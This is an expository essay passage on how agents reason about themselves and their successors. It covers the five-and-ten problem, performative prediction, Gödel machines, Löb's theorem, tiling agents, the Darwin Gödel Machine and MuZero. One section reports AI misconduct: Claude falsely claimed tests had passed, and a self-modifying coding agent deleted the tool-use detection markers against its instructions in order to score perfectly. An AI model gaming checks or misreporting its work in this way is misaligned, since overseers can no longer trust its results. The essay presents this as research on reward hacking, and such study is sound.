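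The premise also seems too strong for this argument. An honest accountant may not know which of two jobs she will choose, but she can be confident that she will not steal from either employer. She can know this and still deliberate about which job to take. A safety checker needs this kind of limited prediction, and the argument does not show that it must also predict everything else the agent will decide.

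### Choosing between five dollars and ten

Self-prediction can also interfere with a simple choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and reasons by proof, but still takes the $5.

The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. A reader would expect the agent to take the $10, but in logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. So if the agent does not take the $10, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true.

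Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The agent can reason about it as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent will find it if it searches for long enough.
2. The proof gives $5 for one choice and $0 for the other, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10.
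4. So if S has a proof, S is true.

The agent can prove the fourth step by examining its own program. By Löb's theorem, whenever "if S has a proof, then S is true" can be proved, S can be proved too. So a proof of S exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

S is true, although it looks false, and the agent has made no logical mistake. Its error is to treat a true statement about what it will do as useful information about what would happen if it did something else. More thinking would not correct this error, and the agent never sees what would have happened because it never takes the $10.

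An agent that calculates with probabilities has a related problem. To find the probability of getting a certain amount if it takes the $10, it divides the probability that it takes the $10 and gets that amount by the probability that it takes the $10. If it is certain that it will take the $5, both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined.

One proposed repair makes the agent behave a little like the box with the lamp. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that, to avoid misleading proofs, an agent must be willing to defy a proof that it will take a particular action. Suppose the agent first searches for a proof that it will not take the $10, and takes the $10 if it finds one. Finding such a proof would make the agent do what the proof ruled out, so if the agent's reasoning is sound, it will never find one. The argument for S depends on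 the agent not taking the $10. If the search is thorough enough, the agent would discover this consequence before acting on S, so the argument no longer works.

Demski and Garrabrant discuss another repair, in which the agent occasionally acts at random. If it faced the choice many times and once in every hundred tries took the bill it did not prefer, it would soon learn that the $10 bill is worth $10. After that, the experiments would cost it an average of five cents per choice. The agent must not be able to predict when it will experiment, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

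A machine can still learn the wrong lesson from random experiments. In one example, a person applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The person might gain by stealing once at random, because the interviewer could not have predicted it. But they would not gain from a policy of stealing, because the interviewer would detect it and give the job to someone else.

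People have no trouble taking the $10, and Demski and Garrabrant do not expect real AI systems to get stuck on this problem. They use it to show that researchers do not fully understand how an agent inside the world should reason about actions it will not take. A planner avoids the difficulty if it treats its action as an input and works out how the rest of the world would respond. That works well when the rest of the world contains no copies of the agent and nobody who can predict it.

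### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

A forecast can affect events without making itself false. The sociologist Robert Merton, quoted in *Self-fulfilling prophecy*, noted that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit, whereas a false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make the bank fail by leading depositors to withdraw their money.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction **performative** if it influences the outcome it is about. They call a forecasting model **performatively stable** if its predictions match the outcomes that follow when people act on them. Such a model's predictions are a **fixed point**, meaning that the forecaster has no reason to change them after people have acted on them.

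Suppose a forecaster announces the share of a bank's customers who will withdraw their savings this week. Call this forecast f. A fifth of the customers will withdraw whatever she says, and the forecast frightens others, so that the actual share is

r = 0.2 + 0.5f

If she forecasts 20 per cent, 30 per cent withdraw. If she forecasts 60 per cent, 50 per cent withdraw. To be right, she needs r = f:

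f = 0.2 + 0.5f
0.5f = 0.2
f = 0.4

If she announces 40 per cent, 20 per cent withdraw regardless and another 20 per cent withdraw because of the forecast, which makes 40 per cent in total.

She can also find this number without knowing the formula, by using each week's result as the next week's forecast. Starting from zero, her forecasts would be 0, 20, 30, 35 and 37.5 per cent, and the gap between the forecast and the number would halve each week. If each extra percentage point in the forecast changed the outcome by b points instead of half a point, the gap would be multiplied by b each week. The forecasts would settle on the number if b is between −1 and 1.

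Machine-learning engineers do something similar when they retrain a model on data that its predictions have influenced. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining reaches a stable point with nearly the smallest possible error. A later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), describes similar results for cases where several models retrain at once and where people lose trust after a bad forecast. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), Hardt considers outcomes that depend partly on something the model does not influence, such as the quality of a product. He proved that suitably controlled retraining moves towards this independent part even if the model's influence is much larger.

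If the actual share changes without jumps as the forecast changes, at least one fixed point must exist. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 per cent or above a forecast of 100 per cent, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 100 per cent.

The box with the lamp has no fixed point because its response jumps. Suppose the card can now state a probability, and the box switches the lamp on only if this forecast is below 50 per cent. The lamp is then certain to be on for any forecast below 50 and certain to be off for any other, so no forecast matches the actual probability. If the box instead switched the lamp on with a probability of 100 per cent minus the forecast, a forecast of 50 per cent would be correct. But repeated correction would not find it, because a forecast of 20 per cent would lead to 80, then back to 20.

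A correct forecast can still do harm. In the bank example, announcing 40 per cent is correct but causes twice as many withdrawals as falsely announcing zero. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes between wanting an accurate prediction and wanting to influence what happens. A doctor who warns a patient of a high risk of disease usually hopes that treatment will prove the warning wrong.

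The choice is harder when there is more than one fixed point. Suppose 10 per cent of customers withdraw their money if the forecast is below 50 per cent, but 98 per cent do if it is 50 per cent or more. A forecast of either 10 or 98 per cent would prove correct, but the bank would collapse after the second. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the first.

Scoring forecasts for accuracy may even favour the collapse. Suppose a company scores the forecast separately for each customer, by squaring the difference between the stated probability and what the customer did (1 for withdrawing, 0 for not). If a forecast of 10 per cent comes true, the average error is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If a forecast of 98 per cent comes true, the average error is only about 0.02, because almost every customer does the same thing. A system that chose its forecasts to minimise this error would cause the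 bank run.

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), an engineer at a company that sells a general prediction machine begins to worry that the machine will favour predictions that make themselves come true. This could happen even if the machine had no goals. Ordinary training does not directly reward a model for changing future outcomes, because it adjusts the model to match past ones. But if the bank's model happened to start with a forecast of 60 per cent, 98 per cent of customers would withdraw, and retraining on that result would keep the forecast high. A company that compared several models and kept the one with the lowest error would also select a model whose forecast causes the bank run.

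Forecasts that influence people can also make those people harder to learn about. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, studied how well a model's results for one group carry over to a larger population when both react to its predictions. They found a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, an app's current users do what its model predicts while the wider public does the opposite, so the model looks accurate in the company's data but fails when the app reaches everyone else.

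When any of several forecasts would come true if announced, whoever announces the forecast can choose the outcome. Demski and Garrabrant note that a powerful predictor can control an agent in this way, but the agent can protect itself by choosing in advance how it will respond to different predictions. The bank's customers could do the same by agreeing to leave their money there whatever the forecast, which would make a forecast of 98 per cent wrong.

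## A program that rewrites itself: trusting a successor whose actions cannot be foreseen

No forecaster can correctly predict the box with the lamp if she shows it her forecast. A self-improving AI has a more ordinary problem when it builds a successor, because the successor is meant to choose better actions than the AI can. If the AI could easily compute what the successor would do in every situation, it could take those actions itself and would gain little by building the successor.

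The AI might still gain speed from a successor. If the AI needs an hour to work out each action and the successor needs a second, the AI could check a few of the successor's actions in advance, but not all of them. A successor that receives forty yes-or-no observations before acting could face 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, different situations. Spending an hour on each would take the AI about 125 million years. The AI therefore needs more general grounds for deciding whether to run the successor.

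### Predicting the winner without the moves

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, points out that the programmers decided to run Deep Blue without knowing which moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, so they could conclude that its moves would be aimed at winning and well chosen.

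**Vingean reflection** means reasoning about an agent, often one's own successor, whose exact actions one cannot predict. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An agent needs to reason this way even about itself. A chess program deciding whether to search for another minute cannot yet predict which move it will find, because if it could, it would not need the extra search. It should continue only if it expects that search to be aimed at winning.

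*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more recent example. An amateur playing against the chess program Stockfish 17 can easily predict that she will lose, even though she can't predict its moves, because that would require playing as well as it does.

The amateur can expect to lose without guessing Stockfish's moves correctly, even though the moves determine the result, because she bases her expectation on a comparison of their abilities. If she instead assigned a probability to each move Stockfish might make and used these guesses to work out who would win, she might give herself a fair chance, because the guesses reflect her own idea of a good move. But she knows that Stockfish has worked out consequences of the rules that she has missed, so if it makes a move that looks bad to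 her, she should conclude that she has misjudged the move.

Researchers who study self-modifying agents express this kind of trust as a general statement: for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b serves the goal. An agent that could prove this would not have to check a trillion situations one by one.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical machine that can rewrite any part of its own program, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works as follows:

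1. The machine starts with a program in two parts. One part acts in the world, using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs.
2. The designers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own text, what they know about the environment, and the rewards and costs of different events.
3. The proof searcher writes a candidate program called *switchprog*, which would rewrite the machine, and looks for a proof that running it now is better than continuing to search.
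4. If it finds such a proof, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may replace anything in the original program, including the proof searcher.

A utility function defines "better". In Schmidhuber's main example, it is the total reward the machine can expect from the present time t until the end of its life at time T:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step and E means the average over the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The costs of computation count too, including the cost of searching for proofs. The machine must prove that

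u(run *switchprog* now) > u(keep searching)

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of any rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but the machine would probably find a better one if it kept searching, so the expected reward of continuing is 125. Then the inequality is false, and the machine should wait. Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for another. He calls such rewrites globally optimal, but they are optimal only relative to the utility function, the axioms and the way the machine was already searching.

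The machine only has to show which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either one. For example, it might prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time the rewrite takes, without working out how much reward it will eventually earn. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the most reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its starting program begins with a long setup phase that earns nothing. A short proof can show that it should stop the setup and press the lever.

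The machine can also work without an exact model of the environment, because its axioms can allow for many possible environments and it can prove statements about probabilities. When it needs the result of one of its own calculations, it can run the calculation and use the result as a premise, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

The machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Some useful rewrites may have no proof from its axioms, and others may have proofs that take too long to find. Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher divides its time among all possible methods of finding a proof and gives longer methods much smaller shares. In a language with 16 instructions, a method 16 instructions long receives about one part in 18 billion billion of the time. If that method needs a thousand steps to produce the proof, the whole search takes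 about 2 × 10²² steps, which would take a computer performing a billion steps a second roughly 600,000 years. Schmidhuber hoped that the machine would find some easier proofs early and use them to speed up its search.

### Löb's theorem

A machine that acts on proofs has a further problem if its successor will also act on proofs. Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff studied it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They called such agents "tiling" because each one builds another much like itself, the way identical tiles repeat across a floor.

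Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the action serves its goal. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b serves the goal. To approve the successor, the agent must still show that whenever T proves this, b does serve the goal.

**Löb's theorem**, which also led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5, rules out this last step in most cases, even though the agent already relies on T for its own actions. By this theorem, for any statement S and any theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S.

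The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Make a new theory by adding "S is false" to T. The new theory can now prove that T does not prove S.
3. If adding "S is false" led to a contradiction, T would prove S. So by proving that T does not prove S, the new theory proves that it is itself consistent.
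4. By Gödel's result, the new theory must be inconsistent. Adding "S is false" to T therefore does lead to a contradiction, so T proves S.

If T could prove that all its own proofs were reliable, it would prove every statement, including "0 = 1". For a consistent T to show that a proof of "b serves the goal" would be reliable, it must already prove that b serves the goal. The agent would therefore have to check the successor's possible actions one at a time, which is what it was trying to avoid.

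Schmidhuber's machine may have the same difficulty. Doubling the speed of its proof searcher seems an obvious improvement only because faster proofs lead to better actions. To prove that they do, the machine would seem to need some assurance that what it proves in the future will be true.

### Successors with weaker theories

If the agent adds an axiom stating that whatever T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T. But the agent now uses a stronger theory than T, and by Löb's theorem it cannot approve a successor that uses the same stronger theory.

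Call ordinary arithmetic T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ with an added axiom that T₀'s proofs are reliable, T₂ be T₁ with an added axiom that T₁'s proofs are reliable, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can build one that uses T₂, which can build one that uses T₁, and so on down to T₀. The agent that uses T₀ cannot approve any successor of this kind. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the **Löbian obstacle**. Starting with T₁₀₀ only postpones the problem by a hundred generations.

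The successors do not necessarily become worse at ordinary tasks. Each can be faster than its parent and can prove the same everyday facts about bridges or chess positions that T₀ can. But they lose the ability to prove things about reasoning itself, which a self-improving agent needs in order to keep improving.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares returned to the problem in a 2015 MIRI technical report. They wanted an agent's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even if those versions were far more intelligent. They studied formal proofs because they knew of no better mathematical model of abstract reasoning about a successor, though they did not expect real AI systems to act only on proofs.

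### Two partial solutions

One way to stop the theories getting weaker, called parametric polymorphism, is to use a single theory for every generation and leave its level unspecified. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. It also has an axiom that if κ is above zero and the theory proves a claim about κ, the claim is true of κ − 1. At time t, an agent may act only if it can prove that its goal will be met at every step up to t + κ.

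Its successor starts at time t + 1 and follows the same rule, so it must prove that the goal will be met up to t + 1 + κ. The parent can rely on this proof after replacing κ with κ − 1. The time limit then becomes t + 1 + (κ − 1) = t + κ, the same limit the parent has to prove. If κ is zero, the parent only needs to check its own step. The theory does not conflict with Löb's theorem because the theory cannot rule out that κ is zero, in which case its own proofs need not be reliable.

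The drawback is that the designer has to divide the goal into separate time steps. This works for "keep the reactor below 900 degrees at every step" but not for "finish the bridge eventually." *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a post on LessWrong, describes an extension that uses infinite numbers to handle some goals that an agent must achieve eventually, even if the agent can wait before choosing a deadline. Other goals remain hard to express.

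The procrastination paradox shows why such goals are difficult. Suppose an agent must make sure that someone eventually presses a button. It can press the button today or leave it to a successor with the same goal. If it fully trusted its successor's proofs, it could conclude that the successor would ensure the button got pressed, so it would be safe to wait. Every successor could reason the same way, and nobody would ever press the button.

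The other approach, called the consistency waterfall, uses a weaker theory at each generation, in a sequence that never runs out. Each theory proves only that the next one is consistent, not that everything it proves is true. This is enough for some goals. Suppose the successor proves that a control program will never open a certain valve. If the program in fact opened it at step 5,012, running the program for that many steps would prove that it does. The successor's theory would then prove both that the valve opens and that it never opens, which is impossible if the theory is consistent. The program therefore never opens the valve.

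The same argument fails for a proof that the program will eventually open the valve. If the program never opens it, no finite number of steps will reveal the mistake, so a consistent theory can still prove the false claim. The waterfall therefore works only for goals of the form "this never happens", where a computer could check each step.

The designer can keep the sequence going with a countdown from a number, k, that probably does not exist. If all proofs in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, were numbered, k would be the number of the first one that ends in a contradiction. The nth theory assumes that if k exists, k − n levels of consistency remain. Each successor has one level fewer. If set theory is consistent, k does not exist and the countdown never reaches zero, but the agents can't prove that it never will.

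Reasoning with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it does not apply to agents that reason this way. Such an agent can think a successor's proof is 99.9 per cent likely to be right without claiming to prove that it is. But Armstrong did not show that these agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next. Demski and colleagues sketch some conditions under which agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility would do so. Logical induction could give such an agent probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet proved.

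Small risks can still add up. If each new version has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of losing the original goal, the chance that the goal survives a thousand versions is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

### Testing instead of proving

Real AI systems have more immediate difficulties with proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered giving a coding agent a tool for running tests. The tool might help or confuse the agent, depending on how its language model was trained, and nobody can prove in advance which will happen. Their system instead tries each change and measures the result.

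Their system began with a single coding agent. It consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent could rewrite the code around the language model but not the model itself. Each round had four steps:

1. The system chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. This agent looked at the records of its own test results, proposed one new feature, and added it to a copy of its code.
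3. The system tested the new agent on 10 coding tasks. If it could still edit code, it went on to 50 more, and the most promising agents went on to 200 in all.
4. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test based on real software repositories. The original agent solved 20 per cent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent could edit parts of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and could make several attempts at a task and choose the best one. The scores depended on models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

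Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent, in rounds 4 and 56, temporarily lowered the score. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that always modified its latest agent, and another in which the original agent made all the changes. Both did worse than the full system. With a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the original agent solved 19 per cent, so the best agent had not simply learned the quirks of one model.

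These tests could show only what they measured. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. Claude sometimes reported that a program had passed all its tests without running them. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in Claude's own text, it was imitating a tool call. The maximum score in this experiment was 2.

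One agent reached 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing invented tool calls from the output. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. Without markers, the checker found no imitations, even though Claude was still inventing tool use. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents and report that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the program.

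Requiring a proof would not have prevented this, because neither proofs nor tests can correct a goal that leaves out what the designer cares about. If the utility function had been the score on that check, a Gödel machine could have proved that deleting the markers would raise the score.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose search judges each agent by its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 50 per cent of the tasks but its offspring average 40, while another solves 40 per cent and its offspring average 55. A search based on individual scores would favour the first, but one based on clades would favour the second. The clade's performance is closer to what a self-improving system needs to know, because an agent that programs well may not be good at designing better agents.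 But the system still learns about the descendants mostly by building and testing them.

The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its archive and its method of choosing parents outside the agents' control. The more of its own improvement process a system can rewrite, the more careful the designer has to be to keep the tests out of its reach.

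### Modifications that carry proofs

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that proofs are becoming practical for some kinds of self-modification. Language models can now propose a change together with a proof that it preserves a chosen property, and a small, trusted program can check the proof. Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, just as multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easier than finding the factors of 8,633.

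Amin divides a self-rewriting system into the program that will change, a proposer that suggests changes, and a gate that accepts or rejects them. Only the gate has to be reliable, so the proposer can be a person, a language model or a search program that nobody has to trust.

In her example, the program is an interpreter, which runs other programs and lets them change how it works. It normally cannot evaluate an expression such as (2 3 4), because 2 is a number and not an operation. The gate accepted a change that makes this expression mean 2 × 3 × 4, which is 24. The change came with a proof that it would not alter the results of programs that already worked. For example, (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate refused another change that would have doubled every numerical result, because no such proof was possible for it.

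Approving a change did not require predicting which programs people would run on the modified interpreter. But the gate did not check whether the change was useful, and its rule would reject a bug fix that corrected a wrong result in an existing program. Designers can choose a different rule, but each rule protects only the properties they thought to include. Proving that a change preserves one of these properties is much easier than proving, as a Gödel machine must, that the change leads to a better future overall.

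A system may also change the gate itself, but only if the change passes another gate one level higher. This resembles the ladder of theories in the Löbian obstacle, where trust in one level comes from the level above. Amin leaves open both the theory of such repeated checks and the question of which programs and gates cannot work together.

### What a successor's behaviour reveals

Abstract trust in a successor, like the passenger's confidence that he will reach the airport, covers only the successor's goal. It requires knowing what that goal is and how well the successor pursues it.

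Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. An AI that trains a neural network as its successor may not be able to read a goal from the network's code and may have to infer it from the network's behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer watched it, and that it always chooses the action with the best expected result according to its world model.

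In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, two of which have good blood pressure. A works for 40 per cent of patients and B for 60 per cent, so the AI prefers B. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The observer needs to know which treatment the AI will choose for these patients.

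The table shows two world models that the AI might have. They match on everything the observer has seen but make different predictions about patients who take the drug.

| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Works without the drug | Works with the drug, model 1 | Works with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | B | B | B |
| 2 | poor | B | neither | A |
| 3 | poor | A | B | A |
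| 4 | good | both | both | both |
| 5 | poor | neither | B | A |

With the drug, B works for 80 per cent of patients in model 1 and A for 20 per cent, so an AI with this model chooses B. In model 2, A works for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent, so the AI chooses A. We could not tell which model the AI has by watching it treat patients without the drug, however long we watched. It has the same goal and is equally competent with either model, but its choice with the drug depends on which one it has.

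Behaviour still gives some information. The drug changes nothing for patients whose blood pressure is already good, and B works for all of these patients, who make up 40 per cent of the total. So the AI must believe that B will work for at least 40 per cent of patients who take the drug. A fails for one of the two types with good blood pressure, so the AI must believe that A will work for at most 80 per cent. The expected advantage of B over A is therefore at least 40 − 80 = −40 percentage points. To rule out A, the observer would need this lower bound to be above zero.

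This can happen if the new setting resembles most of what the observer has already seen. Suppose 90 per cent of patients naturally had good blood pressure. Within that group, the patients B worked for made up 80 per cent of all patients, and those A failed for made up 60 per cent of all patients. The AI would have to believe that B works for at least 80 per cent of patients who take the drug and A for at most 40 per cent, so it would not choose A.

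Bellot and colleagues proved that an observer cannot rule out any decision by the AI if the AI learns that something in its environment has changed and the observer knows nothing about the nature of the change. The same is true if the AI might be pursuing an unknown goal of its own. A partial match between its goal and the intended one helps the observer a little. In the original example, if the AI's own measure agrees for at least 90 per cent of the patients who are healthy by the hospital's measure, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −40 to −64 percentage points.

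An AI building a successor can do better than this observer because it can test the successor in several environments, which Bellot and colleagues show gives tighter limits, and can use what it knows about the successor's design and training. In the medical example, even one trial with patients who take the drug could show which treatment the AI prefers for them. But the builder has to think to run that trial before handing over control, and a more capable successor may create situations that its builder never thought to test.

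## MuZero: planning with a model that leaves most of the world out

Deep Blue and Stockfish look ahead using the rules of chess, which their programmers gave them. Outside board games, programmers rarely have a complete set of rules to supply, so an agent has to learn how its environment responds to its actions. MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learns a world model from experience and plans with it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero matched an earlier program, AlphaZero, at chess, shogi and Go without using the rules of each game, which AlphaZero relied on. It also set records for the average score across 57 Atari video games.

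### One move of Go

MuZero consists of three neural networks and a search procedure. It chooses a move in Go as follows:

1. The representation network turns the last eight board positions into a large set of numbers, called the internal state.
2. The search follows moves that look promising until it reaches one it has not yet tried.
3. The dynamics network takes the internal state before that move, together with the move itself, and computes the next internal state and any immediate reward.
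4. The prediction network estimates the value of the new state, meaning the total reward the program can expect from there. It also gives a probability for each possible next move.
5. The search averages the new value into the score of every move that led there.
6. After 800 rounds of steps 2 to 5, the program plays a move, favouring those it tried most often. Once the opponent has replied, it encodes the real board and starts again.

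In step 2, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is its probability from the prediction network, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The factor of 1.25 rises very slowly as N grows. Suppose the search has tried move A 80 times and move B 20 times. A has an average value of 0.60 and a probability of 0.6, while B has 0.55 and 0.3. The formula gives 0.69 for A and 0.73 for B, so the search tries B next, even though A's average value is slightly higher.

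Each round adds one new position, so MuZero examines about 800 positions before it moves. There are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to play the first ten moves of Go on an empty board of 361 points, and most games last far longer. In Atari games, which offer fewer actions, 50 rounds were enough.

### What the internal state leaves out

The three networks learn together from recorded games. Starting from a real position, the program steps its model through the next five moves that were actually played and adds up the errors:

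total error = sum over all steps of (reward error + value error + policy error)

The correct reward is the one the program actually received. In board games, the correct value is the final result. The policy error compares the predicted probabilities with the share of the search's tries that went to each move.

MuZero's training loss does not measure whether its internal state resembles the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require that state to match the true state of the game, or even to contain enough information to redraw the board or screen. An Atari frame at the resolution they used contains 27,648 colour values, but for each step ahead MuZero predicts only a reward, a value and the probabilities of at most 18 joystick actions.

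The original model also leaves out chance, because each action leads to exactly one next internal state. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, a later version called Stochastic MuZero can handle games of chance such as backgammon.

MuZero simulates in one sense, since it computes a sequence of internal states. But these states don't have to correspond to anything in the game beyond its rewards, values and good moves, so a successful plan isn't evidence that MuZero could have predicted what the screen would look like.

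### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined exactly what such a model has to get right. Many planning methods estimate how good a state s is by looking one step ahead:

new estimate for s = average of [r + γ × v(s′)]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, v is the current estimate of each state's value, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A world model has **value equivalence** if it gives the same result as the real environment for every policy and every function v in some chosen set, even if it is wrong about everything else.

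Suppose the background of a video game turns red or blue with equal probability after each move, with no effect on the score. Each move earns 1 point, γ is 0.9, and v is 10 for either colour. The correct new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A model that always predicts a red background also gives 10, so it is value equivalent for this v. A second function gives 10 for red and 0 for blue, which average to 5. The correct estimate for this function is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, but the model still gives 10, so it is not value equivalent for both functions.

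Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of models that qualify. If every policy and every function is included, only a perfect model qualifies. For an environment with 100 states and four actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 40,000 entries. Each independent function adds 400 equations, one for each combination of state and action, so 100 such functions determine the whole table, though a planner may need far fewer.

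They also proved that training a model with limited capacity to match the environment as closely as possible can make it get the values wrong, even when another model of the same size would get them right.

### A choice between chaos and a sure reward

Gwern used value equivalence in his reply to Heninger's post about pinball. In his example, an agent can either enter a chaotic environment that nobody can predict even one step ahead or take another action that earns the maximum reward.

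Suppose the maximum reward is 10 and one action is sure to earn it. The chaotic action might earn 0, 6 or 10, so it can't beat the sure reward. An agent that wrongly expects 2 from the chaotic action and one that wrongly expects 9 will both make the best choice. They only need to know that the chaotic action can't earn more than 10.

If the sure reward is only 7 and the chaotic action yields either 10 or nothing, the agent also needs to know whether the chance of getting 10 is above 70 per cent, but it still does not need to predict the course of events.

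Gwern concluded that there is no general relationship between how hard an environment is to model and how powerful an agent in it can be. His example shows that an agent doesn't always have to predict chaos to act well, but as in pinball, the agent needs a good option that avoids the chaos. It also needs a way to learn that the second action gives a reward of 10, such as trying it.

### Where MuZero's model fails

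A model trained to predict values may still predict them incorrectly. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle at a wall of bricks. They compared the rewards each model predicted with the rewards the agent would actually have received.

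For the agents' own policies, the predictions were very accurate a step or two ahead but got worse with each further step. The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four actions in the other two. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. This makes sense because the model had learned from the agent's own games, which contained few unlikely sequences.

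This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, because a planner can't identify a good unfamiliar strategy if its model gives that strategy the wrong value. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training gave very inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

He and colleagues also tested a search that ignored the prediction network's probabilities and treated all actions alike. This search worked with a perfect model, but with the learned model it worked only to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. They concluded that the probabilities both save time and keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

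MuZero's model was much better in Go than in Atari games. When Schrittwieser and colleagues let the program search for up to a hundred times longer per move in Go than it had during training, it played as well as AlphaZero did with a perfect model. In Atari games, searching for more than about 100 rounds didn't improve play. The program also played well without searching, using only its prediction network, so the network had apparently learned much of what earlier searches had found.

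### Compounding errors and replanning

A learned model's errors compound because each prediction becomes the input for the next one. Suppose every step adds an error of 0.01 and also multiplies the existing error by 1.5. After k steps, the total is

0.01 × (1.5ᵏ − 1) / 0.5

The error is 0.13 after five steps and 1.13 after ten. If the predicted values range from 0 to 1, the ten-step prediction is useless. Unlike those in pinball, these errors would arise even if the agent knew the starting state exactly, because the model is slightly wrong.

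MuZero plays one move, observes the result and plans again, so errors from one plan do not carry over into the next. An agent that carried out a ten-step plan without observing the results along the way would depend on its least accurate predictions. Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that engineers use the same method, called model predictive control, to limit the effects of prediction errors and outside disturbances.

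Replanning, like feedback in pinball, doesn't help after an irreversible step. It also uses the same model every time, so if the model consistently overrates an action, the agent may keep choosing it until further training corrects the error.

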